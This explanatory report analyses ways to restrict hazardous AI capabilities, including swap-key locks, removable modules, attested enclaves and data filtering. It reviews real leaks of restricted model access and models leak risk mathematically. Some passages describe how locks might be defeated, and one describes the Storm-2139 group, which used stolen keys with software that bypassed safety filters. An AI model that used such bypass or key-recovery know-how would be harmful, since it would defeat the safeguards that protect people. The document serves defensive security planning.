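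In another test the team applied random parts of the key, and recall stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of its swaps. A thief who intercepts part of the key therefore gains very little, but a holder who leaks a key will probably leak all of it.

The team also found that training leaves traces in the weights. The swappable neurons tend to have smaller values than the rest, and a simple detector found them with an F1 score of about 54%. F1 combines the share of the swappable neurons it found with the share of its guesses that were right. Someone who identified the swappable neurons would still have to work out where each one goes, and the number of possible pairings is enormous, though a better detector could narrow the search.

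El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model larger than 650 million parameters and have no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure. They did not search systematically for the swaps or analyze the model's internal activity. These gaps are serious for open weights, because anyone who downloads the file also downloads the hidden ability and can spend years trying to unlock it. If someone finds a way to calculate the swaps, every existing copy becomes dangerous, even if all the holders have kept the secret. A model published without its dangerous module avoids this problem because there is no hidden module to find.

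*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method that also withholds part of the model. It sets a small group of influential weights to zero and gives authorised users the missing values as a key. Without the key, an image classifier got 1.02% of answers right on a 100-category test, about the same as guessing. AdaLoc locks the entire model, so it would protect a private product better than a public model with one restricted ability. The owner can update the model by sending out new key values, but someone who keeps the old values and the locked file can still restore the old version.

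### The same leak on a laptop and on a server

A key for the 650-million-parameter tiered model needs at least 12.7 KiB, which is about 17,400 characters when written out as text and would fit in an email. For a 100-billion-parameter model, El Feghali and colleagues project a key of 266 KiB. Their actual key files are larger than these theoretical minimums because they list every swap as text.

A GRAM module is much bigger. At two bytes per parameter, the 49.2 million parameters of one module take up

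49.2 million × 2 bytes = 98.4 million bytes, or about 98 MB

A connection of 100 megabits per second transfers that in about eight seconds. El Feghali and colleagues count the small size of their keys as an advantage, and small keys are easy to distribute. But the difference in size hardly matters for secrecy, because a dishonest employee or a thief can copy either one almost immediately.

Suppose a developer publishes a tiered model and gives the unlock key to 40 laboratories. All 40 get the same key, because the swaps are built into the one file that everybody downloads. An employee of one laboratory posts the key on a forum. Anyone who has the model can then apply the swaps on a laptop with no internet connection. The developer can end its agreement with that laboratory, or with all 40, and take the model off its website, but people who already have the model and the key can still unlock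 it. Giving each laboratory a different key might show who was responsible for the leak, but the leaked key would still work.

Now suppose the developer runs a model with a removable virology module on its own server, and the 40 laboratories log in. The same employee posts the laboratory's API key. Strangers can use the module until somebody notices and the developer sets m₂ to 0 for that account. The account's next request then goes to a model without virology. The other 39 laboratories can keep working. The developer gives the affected laboratory a new API key and does not need to retrain or replace the model.

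Access to a tiered model would be just as easy to revoke if the model ran on a server. The provider would keep the list of swaps secret and apply them only for approved accounts. Applying them takes about 41 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion parameters. Containing a leak therefore depends more on who runs the model than on how the lock is designed.

### Encrypted weights at the holder's site

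Some organisations cannot send their data to an outside server. A hospital, for example, may have to keep patient records on its own machines. Developers have begun to bring their models to such customers. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported on 3 December that Amazon is making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside customers' own data centres.

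If the customer received ordinary weights, it could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights run inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own administrators. *Amulet* (2025) sets out the usual sequence, which would work as follows for a hazardous tier:

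1. The customer's machine downloads the weights in encrypted form.
2. The machine starts an enclave and loads the serving software into it.
3. The processor measures this software and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software. If they match, the server and the enclave set up a secure key.
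5. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

If someone changes the software, the measurement changes too, and the developer can refuse to supply the key. The developer could therefore require software that includes its classifiers and records use. It would have to plan for the records in particular, because confidential computing can also hide a customer's requests from outsiders, possibly including the developer.

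This arrangement can make a grant revocable even though the weights are in the holder's building. But an enclave that already has the decryption key can keep running the model after the developer withdraws approval. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* therefore treats keeping the authorisation current as part of the problem. If the key expired every 24 hours, a holder that lost its approval would lose access within a day. This would work even if the holder disconnected the machine, as long as the holder could not tamper with the enclave's clock. More frequent renewal shortens the delay, but it also means that shorter connection failures would cut off honest holders.

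Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 chips. Protection slowed the models' answers by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a larger one.

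Security is harder to assess. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. The developer has to trust the chip manufacturers, whose signatures it relies on in step 3, and trust that the approved software has no flaw that lets the weights out. The customer also has physical possession of the machine and can open it.

Sources disagree about whether the weights remain encrypted in the graphics chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chip only controls who may read that memory, and the weights are stored there unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. If this is correct, an attacker who defeats the access control can copy usable weights. Wang and colleagues point out that an enclave protects the place where a model runs but not a copy that has left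 it. They recommend combining an enclave with a lock inside the model, so that a stolen copy does not work without the key.

The technology is already used in buildings that the developer's side controls. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described tests in which outside evaluators examined a Gemini model inside an enclave without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. The tests ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had no physical access to the hardware.

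Customer sites are further behind. The company OPAQUE has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration uses made-up evidence in place of attestations from real chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the most important work in AI security, placed confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

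Attested hardware is therefore a reasonable choice when the developer trusts the holder not to attack its own machine, but the holder's employees or visitors might try to copy a file. It is much riskier when the holder might attack the machine with a government's help, because one successful attack would make the access irrevocable.

### Leaving the ability out

A developer that never trains the dangerous ability into a model has no secret to protect. Roland and colleagues cite Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who filtered selected material out of the training data for open-weight models and found that the models resisted attempts to bring the ability out. In GRAM's scaling tests, filtering became more effective as models grew.

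An attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that enough data and computing power would restore part of the ability. But the attacker has to find the data, pay for the training and know how to do it, while someone who finds a leaked unlock key needs none of this. Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous material, and the result with half the labels missing shows how much a model can still learn about a subject from the material the filter misses.

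The greater drawback is that vetted users also lose the ability. The developer can train a second model for them, but each further combination of abilities requires another training run, and a single run at the largest scale is already very expensive.

GRAM could reduce that cost. The developer would train one model with removable modules, publish the weights without the dangerous modules, and offer those modules only through its own server. If the results hold for larger models, the public weights would be about as safe as those of a filtered model. The developer could give vetted users the dangerous capability and later withdraw it. For a user that cannot send its data out, the developer could run the complete model in attested hardware and require access to be renewed frequently.

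A shared unlock key for open weights is the least attractive way to lock a hazardous tier. Every copy's security then depends on the least careful key holder and on nobody ever working out the key from the weights. A developer should use a shared key only if it could accept everyone eventually having the hazardous capability.

| Lock | Secret | Effect of a leak | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | A word or phrase | Anyone who can reach the model can use the ability; a new password requires more training | Research only; fine-tuning defeats it |
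| Key-conditioned adapter (K-OTG) | The user's key and a server secret | The provider can reject a user while it runs the model; anyone with the files can remove the scrambling | Small tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters |
| Removable module on a server (GRAM) | The holder's credential | The provider switches the module off for that account | Tested up to 5 billion parameters, without assistant training |
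| Removable module as a file (GRAM) | The module, about 98 MB in the 800-million-parameter model | The module works permanently with every copy of the matching model | As above |
| Withheld weights (AdaLoc) | The missing values and their positions | The whole model works permanently for anyone with the locked file | Tested on image classifiers and small language models |
| Tiered Language Model | A list of swaps, at least 12.7 KiB at 650 million parameters | The key works permanently on every copy of that release | Tested up to 650 million parameters; no cryptographic proof |
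| Encrypted weights in attested hardware | The decryption key, protected by the chip | The developer can refuse renewal, but weights copied out of the enclave work permanently | Chips on sale and in use in the cloud; custody standard for customer sites at the demonstration stage |
| Data filtering | None | Nothing to leak; an attacker has to supply data and training | Tested up to 5 billion parameters by Roland and colleagues |

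## How access to restricted AI models has leaked

In most known leaks of AI models, an employee, contractor or customer with legitimate access passed it on or failed to protect it, and outsiders used it without having to break through any security measures. What the developer could do afterwards depended mainly on whether the outsiders had obtained a credential or a file.

### Contractors and vendors

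Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the partners in Project Glasswing. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group met in a private Discord channel, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

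Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and had no evidence that the activity had affected its own core systems or extended beyond that vendor. It did not say in its statement when the access began, how many people were involved or how they got in.

The rest comes from Bloomberg's source and the material Bloomberg saw, and news outlets retold it differently. The Next Web wrote that the group appeared to have had at least some help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported more definitely that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, added that the group also relied on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor,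 a startup that helps train AI models. If all of this is right, weaknesses at two outside companies together exposed the model.

Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly, but only out of curiosity and not for cybersecurity. Outsiders cannot check this, and people who have broken into a restricted system have good reason to say they did no harm.

It is not clear how the incident ended. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, wrote that the investigation was still under way and its scope was uncertain. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since. Because Mythos is a hosted model, the company could cut off the vendor as soon as it knew which account or system to close, but the group would keep any answers it had saved.

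The access lasted at least 14 days. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests that the company learned of the access from journalists, although it may already have known. The group was easy to discover because it demonstrated the model to a reporter.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had legitimate access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that if a group of hobbyists could break in, China must already have done so. The hobbyists had help from a contractor, so their success doesn't show that China has broken in. But a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and it would keep its access secret.

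Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners for their role in defending important software. It had also given at least one vendor access for Anthropic's own purposes, and the leak came through that access. A developer that counts only its approved customers will therefore miss some of the people who can use the hazardous tier.

### Trusted recipients of weights

Two companies lost control of model weights they had given to selected outsiders. Both models are now far behind the best openly available ones, so the cases are useful mainly as history.

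Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and companies, and decided on each application separately. On 3 March, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a copy of the weights. Within days, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

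Meta could reject further applicants, and it asked websites to take down copies, but it could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded. It continued to give the model to researchers, since stopping would have hurt only those who followed the rules. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to criticise the company's weak protections against a leak.

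The other case began on 28 January 2024, when someone uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only as a hosted service. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored less precisely to make the file smaller.

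A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the watermark can also show which customer leaked the model, which is a form of traitor tracing. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it had led the company to the employee. The watermark did not stop people from using the file, and users converted Miqu into formats that were easier to modify and merged it with other models.

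Mistral could still take the matter up with the customer, and it could have demanded that Hugging Face remove the file. Mensch instead left a comment on the download page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral. This was sensible for a company that had already moved on to better models, but it would make no sense if the model could help someone grow a virus.

In both cases the exposure window, the time during which unauthorised people could use a capability they could not get elsewhere, was short because comparable or stronger models were soon released openly. Meta released the stronger Llama 2 to almost everyone on 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the LLaMA leak. It released Llama 3, which was generally stronger than Miqu, on 18 April 2024, less than three months after the Miqu leak. A leaked hazardous tier might stay dangerous for much longer if other developers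 also refused to release anything comparable.

### Insiders

A developer's employees can access material that it never gives to customers. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The documents concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

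During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He assured potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He moved the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

According to the indictment, Google found the uploads at the end of that month, about 19 months after they began. It searched the records of Ding's network activity after learning that he had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of his own company. So Google had recorded the evidence at the time but did not recognise it until the Beijing appearance made him look suspicious. Records of what holders do with a hazardous tier will help little if nobody examines them.

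Google could then close Ding's account and lock his laptop, and the FBI could seize his devices, but these steps could not show that no other copy existed.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

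On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The maximum prison term was ten years for each count of trade-secret theft. Ding is appealing the conviction. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

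The sanctions came more than four years after the first upload. Prosecution may deter some employees, but it is far too slow to contain a leak. The sentence in this case was also light compared with what a stolen frontier model might be worth.

OpenAI discovered a suspected insider much faster. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recording device in a conference room used by executives. The company determined that it had been there for about two days. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and contacts with governments. Security cameras had shown an engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer was not allowed to use it.

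OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera recorded the engineer entering and checking where the device had been hidden. The FBI made the arrest on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed the engineer, who had worked there since July 2025.

Prosecutors brought a single charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Wall Street Journal report. A judge had earlier refused bail because of a significant flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

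The two sides disagree about whether a foreign state was involved. Prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them a different flight. The defence says this man is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem. Prosecutors do not say in the complaint what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings.

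ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating. Even if the charge is proved, this was an attempt to overhear secrets, not a leak of a model. But it suggests that the people who try to obtain a developer's secrets may include employees who have already passed its checks.

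### API keys in public code

Customers leak far more credentials by accident than insiders steal. Programmers often write an API key into a program for testing and then publish the code with the key still in it. The key is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy, so anyone who reads the code can use the account until the provider or the customer disables the key.

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, counted about 29 million new ones on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. More than 1.2 million of these belonged to AI services, 81% more than in 2024. The company sells tools that prevent such leaks, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but it has unusually good data.

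The figure is limited as direct evidence about hazardous tiers, because it includes keys for ordinary chatbots and for services that only supply AI programs with search results or storage, and some of the keys no longer worked when GitGuardian found them. But it does show how often programmers make this mistake, and programmers at vetted organisations could make it too. GitGuardian has also repeatedly found that most of the working secrets it detected in 2022 still worked years later. Many owners either never learn of the leak or do not replace the key.

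The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private models. They included unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and models apparently adapted for Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had automatically warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, and the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub soon afterwards.

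xAI could have revoked this key within minutes of the first warning. Strangers could instead have used it for about two months, because the warning went to the employee who had made the mistake and not to someone responsible for revoking keys. Nobody has reported how many people used it.

In July 2025 Krebs described a similar leak by a US government employee, whose key gave access to more than 50 xAI models. The employee removed the code containing the key from GitHub after a warning, but the key continued to work. People who have already seen a published key can still use it after it is deleted, so the provider has to revoke it.

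### Resold access

Other holders share their access deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in July 2024 OpenAI began to block requests from unsupported countries more strictly. These restrictions created a market for resellers. A reseller opens accounts in a country where the service is available and forwards requests from customers elsewhere to the model. The provider sees the reseller's account and location but not the person who wrote the request.

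In February 2026 Anthropic described a reseller network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed illicit distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers. As in Alibaba's case, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic closed, so the resellers' customers hardly noticed the closures.

Reselling access through thousands of accounts would be harder with a hazardous tier, because each account would require vetting. But a single vetted account can serve many strangers if the provider does not limit its traffic or check who is using it. Because vetted accounts would be scarce, a dishonest employee could also charge more for sharing one.

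Criminals can also resell stolen access. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed keys to Microsoft's hosted AI services, including OpenAI's image generator. Some members developed software that used the keys and bypassed the safety filters. Others adapted this software and sold it with instructions, and their customers used it to make forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities.

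Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024 and sued ten unnamed people that December. A US court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. By then it had revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

Legal action disrupted the group. Microsoft reported that after the seizure some members blamed one another and several wrote to its lawyers to accuse others. The lawsuit came about five months after discovery, whereas Microsoft could disable stolen keys as soon as it identified them. Neither measure could remove the images from circulation.

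Storm-2139 also shows why a provider should treat leaked credentials and jailbreaks as connected problems. The stolen keys gave the group's customers access that was hard to trace to them, and the software then removed the restrictions. Someone who stole access to a hazardous tier would not need a jailbreak to use any abilities the provider had already unlocked for the legitimate holder.

### Stolen login sessions

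In August 2026 Anthropic began locking some users out of their Claude accounts because malware had copied their login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, described the malware as infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and other login data from an infected computer. The infostealers did not target Claude specifically and usually arrived with an unofficial download. One affected user traced the infection to a pirated game.

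Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not stop the thieves because it applies only at sign-in. After that, the server treats anyone who presents a copy of the session cookie, the browser's temporary pass, as the same user. Even the passkey rules that developers adopted in 2026 therefore do not protect a session after login unless the service also ties the session to the device.

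Anthropic signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. It also deleted their saved payment details and refunded unauthorised charges. But it could not clean their computers, so it warned them to remove the malware before doing anything else, because the malware could steal their next session. A thief who had read a user's past conversations would still know what was in them.

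Anthropic did not say how many users were affected or how long the thieves had access, and there is no evidence that they reached Mythos. But vetted users could have their sessions stolen in the same way. An employee might, without knowingly breaking a rule, log in to a hazardous tier from a computer their family also uses for games.

### Common features and missing cases

| Case | People known to be involved | Time to discovery | What the company could undo |
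|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A small group, reportedly helped by one contractor | 14 days until the press report | Future use, but not saved answers |
| LLaMA, 2023 | One anonymous uploader | Public a week after the announcement | Some downloads, through takedown requests |
| Miqu, 2024 | One employee of a customer | Confirmed three days after the upload | Almost nothing; Mistral did not insist on removal |
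| Google trade secrets, 2022–23 | One employee | About 19 months | The employee's access, but not any copies elsewhere |
| OpenAI recording device, 2026 (alleged) | One employee | About two days | OpenAI removed the device; it is unclear whether any recordings got out |
| xAI key, 2025 | One employee exposed it; users unknown | GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March; the key worked until at least 30 April | Future use |
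| Storm-2139, 2024 | At least six people identified, plus customers | Unclear | Future use of each key, but not the images |
| Claude sessions, 2026 | No count published | Unclear | Future use and unauthorised charges |

In each of these cases, outsiders relied on a contractor, a customer, an approved researcher or an employee, and did not have to break into the developer's central systems. Several of the leaks took only one person, so a developer cannot judge a scheme's safety by how trustworthy its holders are on average. Some of the people involved meant no harm.

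Fast revocation also did not guarantee a short leak, because the developers of hosted models took days to months to notice the problem. The developers of LLaMA and Miqu found out about their leaks almost immediately, but knowing early made hardly any difference.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because the people involved drew attention to themselves. The Mythos group gave a demonstration to journalists, and the people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files. Google became suspicious of Ding after he appeared in public as the head of another company. A careful thief would do none of these things. An intelligence service could run copied weights on its own machines for years without sending the developer any requests, so the absence of a publicly known case of this kind is weak evidence that it has never happened.

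Companies also don't disclose some of the leaks they detect. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and had not taken customer data.

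Press coverage also tends to make leaks seem more common than they are, because journalists write about the one contractor who shares access and not about the thousands of people who keep their credentials safe. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people hold access to restricted models, so the reported cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of leaks per holder. Developers could make such an estimate possible by publishing how many people they have admitted, how many grants they have revoked for misuse or theft, and how long each problem lasted before they noticed it.

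## Estimating how many people can hold a key

A designer can calculate how fast the risk of a leak grows with the number of holders, but only with a figure for how often one person leaks. The known cases do not provide that figure, so the designer has to assume a value and check how much the result depends on it.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each of n people has the same probability p of leaking a key in any year, and one person's leak does not make another's more likely. A person keeps the key safe for a year with probability 1 − p. If n people hold it for t years, all nt of these person-years have to pass safely, so

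chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If 50 organisations each have 20 people with the key, there are 1,000 holders. If each holder has a probability p = 0.001 of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Even if the holders are very reliable and each would leak only about once in 10,000 years (p = 0.0001), the chance is about 10% in one year and 39% over five years.

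The designer can also choose an acceptable risk r and solve for the number of holders:

n = ln(1 − r) ÷ (t × ln(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Keeping the five-year risk under 5% at p = 0.0001 allows about 100 people. At p = 0.001 it allows ten.

These limits apply to the number of people who can copy the key, including administrators and contractors. Anthropic allows an organisation up to 75 users with Red Team Access, so two organisations with 75 users each would exceed the limit of 100 if their users held an unlock key instead of accounts.

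If the group changes size, the designer adds up the person-years. A scheme with 1,000 people in its first year and 4,000 in its second reaches 5,000 person-years after two years, which gives it the same 39% risk as 1,000 people over five years. Real schemes can grow faster than this. Project Glasswing's list of organisations quadrupled in about two months. Former employees stay in the count because they may still know an unlock key after the provider closes their accounts.

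### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known estimate of p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide something like a faked Moon landing, and used the formula

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and e is about 2.718. φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year. The resulting error is small when leaks are rare. For 1,000 people at p = 0.0001, the formula gives a yearly risk of 9% when the correct figure is 10%. At p = 0.001 it gives 47% when the correct figure is 63%, because φ cannot exceed 1 even if several people leak.

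Grimes took p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), came out after about six years. Grimes assumed that up to 30,000 people knew, which gives p = 4.09 in a million.
- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became available. With 6,700 people, p = 4.20 in a million.
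- The FBI used unsound forensic tests for about six years after a staff scientist began to warn about them. With 500 people, p = 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest estimate of the chance of a leak, about 4 in a million per person per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of a leak.

| Yearly probability per person | Where it comes from | Risk in one year, 1,000 holders | Risk in five years, 1,000 holders | Holders allowed for a 5% risk over five years |
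|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000409 | Grimes's lowest estimate | 0.4% | 2% | About 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | Assumption | 10% | 39% | About 100 |
| 0.000245 | Grimes's highest estimate | 22% | 71% | About 40 |
| 0.001 | Assumption | 63% | 99% | 10 |

Three days after publication, a reader found an error in the method for groups that change size. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) explained that the total probability of exposure fell in Grimes's graphs as conspirators died, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes had applied the group's final size to the whole period. Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published in March, adds up φ year by year instead. The results for groups of constant size, including the limit of about 2,500, did not change.

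The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many have not. This tends to make p too high. Grimes also counted the NSA's entire workforce as knowing about PRISM, which tends to make p too low. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks that hundreds of people or even tens may have known. If 300 knew, p would be about 4 in 10,000, and the five-year limit would fall from about 2,500 people to 25.

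Grimes acknowledged both uncertainties and chose large headcounts to show that even very discreet conspirators would fail. A low p was therefore a cautious assumption for that argument, but it is risky for somebody who hands out keys because it makes a large group of holders look safe.

### Why a key may leak more often than a secret

Grimes counted a leak only if it exposed the whole conspiracy. Hagen points out that people may tell a friend or a lover, and the story may stop there or survive as a rumour that few believe. But a key has leaked as soon as someone privately hands it to one criminal, who doesn't have to believe anybody because the key is easy to test.

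Key holders also have less reason than conspirators to keep their secret. Conspirators usually suffer if it comes out, whereas a key holder can sell a copy, keep using the original and perhaps never be identified. Edward Snowden took enormous personal risks to expose PRISM, but a key holder could leak an unlock key in a single anonymous forum post.

Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders. A valuable key would attract thieves, and unlike most secrets it has to be stored on computers where people use it. Programmers already publish API keys by mistake, and malware copies login sessions from loyal users. A realistic p has to include sale, carelessness and theft. It could still be low if the issuer keeps the key in hardware that prevents copying, but a low p is not a safe assumption for a string of text that holders can paste into a message.

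Holders' risks are also correlated. Twenty colleagues may use the same network, the same administrator and the same password manager, so one break-in can expose all of their copies. Suppose p = 0.0001 covers only individual mistakes and betrayals, and each of the 50 organisations also has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes the key. Both numbers are assumptions. The yearly risk is then

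1 − 0.9999^1000 × 0.99^50 ≈ 45%

Without the break-ins it was 10%. In this example, making every employee perfectly trustworthy would lower the risk only to about 39%.

Correlation can lower the chance of a first leak. If p = 0.001 already includes break-ins, and all 20 people at an organisation leak together or not at all, there are only 50 independent chances of a leak. The yearly risk is then about 5% instead of 63%. A designer who takes p from somebody else's data therefore needs to know whether it covers only individual failures or also shared ones. A flaw in software that every organisation uses can expose all the holders of a hosted tier at once, even if each has a separate credential.

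### How long a leak lasts

The chance of a leak does not distinguish between a password that works for an hour and an unlock key that works for ever. For that the designer needs the expected exposure:

expected exposure per year = leaks per year × average length of each leak

A leaked key to a hosted model works until the provider detects the leak and cuts off access. When access cannot be revoked, the designer counts only the exposure window, which ends when the same ability becomes freely available.

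With 1,000 holders and an assumed yearly leak probability p of 0.0001 per holder, there are 0.1 leaks per year on average. If each leak of a hosted model lasts 14 days, which is how long outsiders had been using Mythos Preview when the press reported it, the expected exposure is 1.4 days per year. If each leak of an irrevocable grant lasts six months, it is about 18 days per year. The irrevocable grant therefore has 13 times as much expected exposure, even though its holders are equally careful. To match the hosted model, the designer would have to cut the number of holders from 1,000 to 77.

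If an openly released model catches up six months after launch, a leaked key can do harm for at most six months. A key that leaks halfway through that period can do harm for only three. If leaks are equally likely throughout the period, the average exposure is three months, and an irrevocable grant is six or seven times worse than a revocable one.

The advantage of a hosted model also depends on the provider noticing that a key has leaked. xAI's leaked key worked for about two months, although the company could have disabled it in minutes. If a provider never notices a careful thief, exposure through a hosted model lasts as long as exposure through an unlock key.

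### How soon open models catch up

How long an irrevocable leak matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

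In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar result for the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

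The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December. That figure includes the 29 days since its weights came out, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The lag at release was 64 days, so a key leaked at the launch of an equally capable closed model would have mattered for that long. Other major open releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

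These figures may understate the lag behind a hazardous tier. Raschka measures the lag from when a model with the same score became publicly available, but developers may have had restricted or private models that reached that score earlier. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

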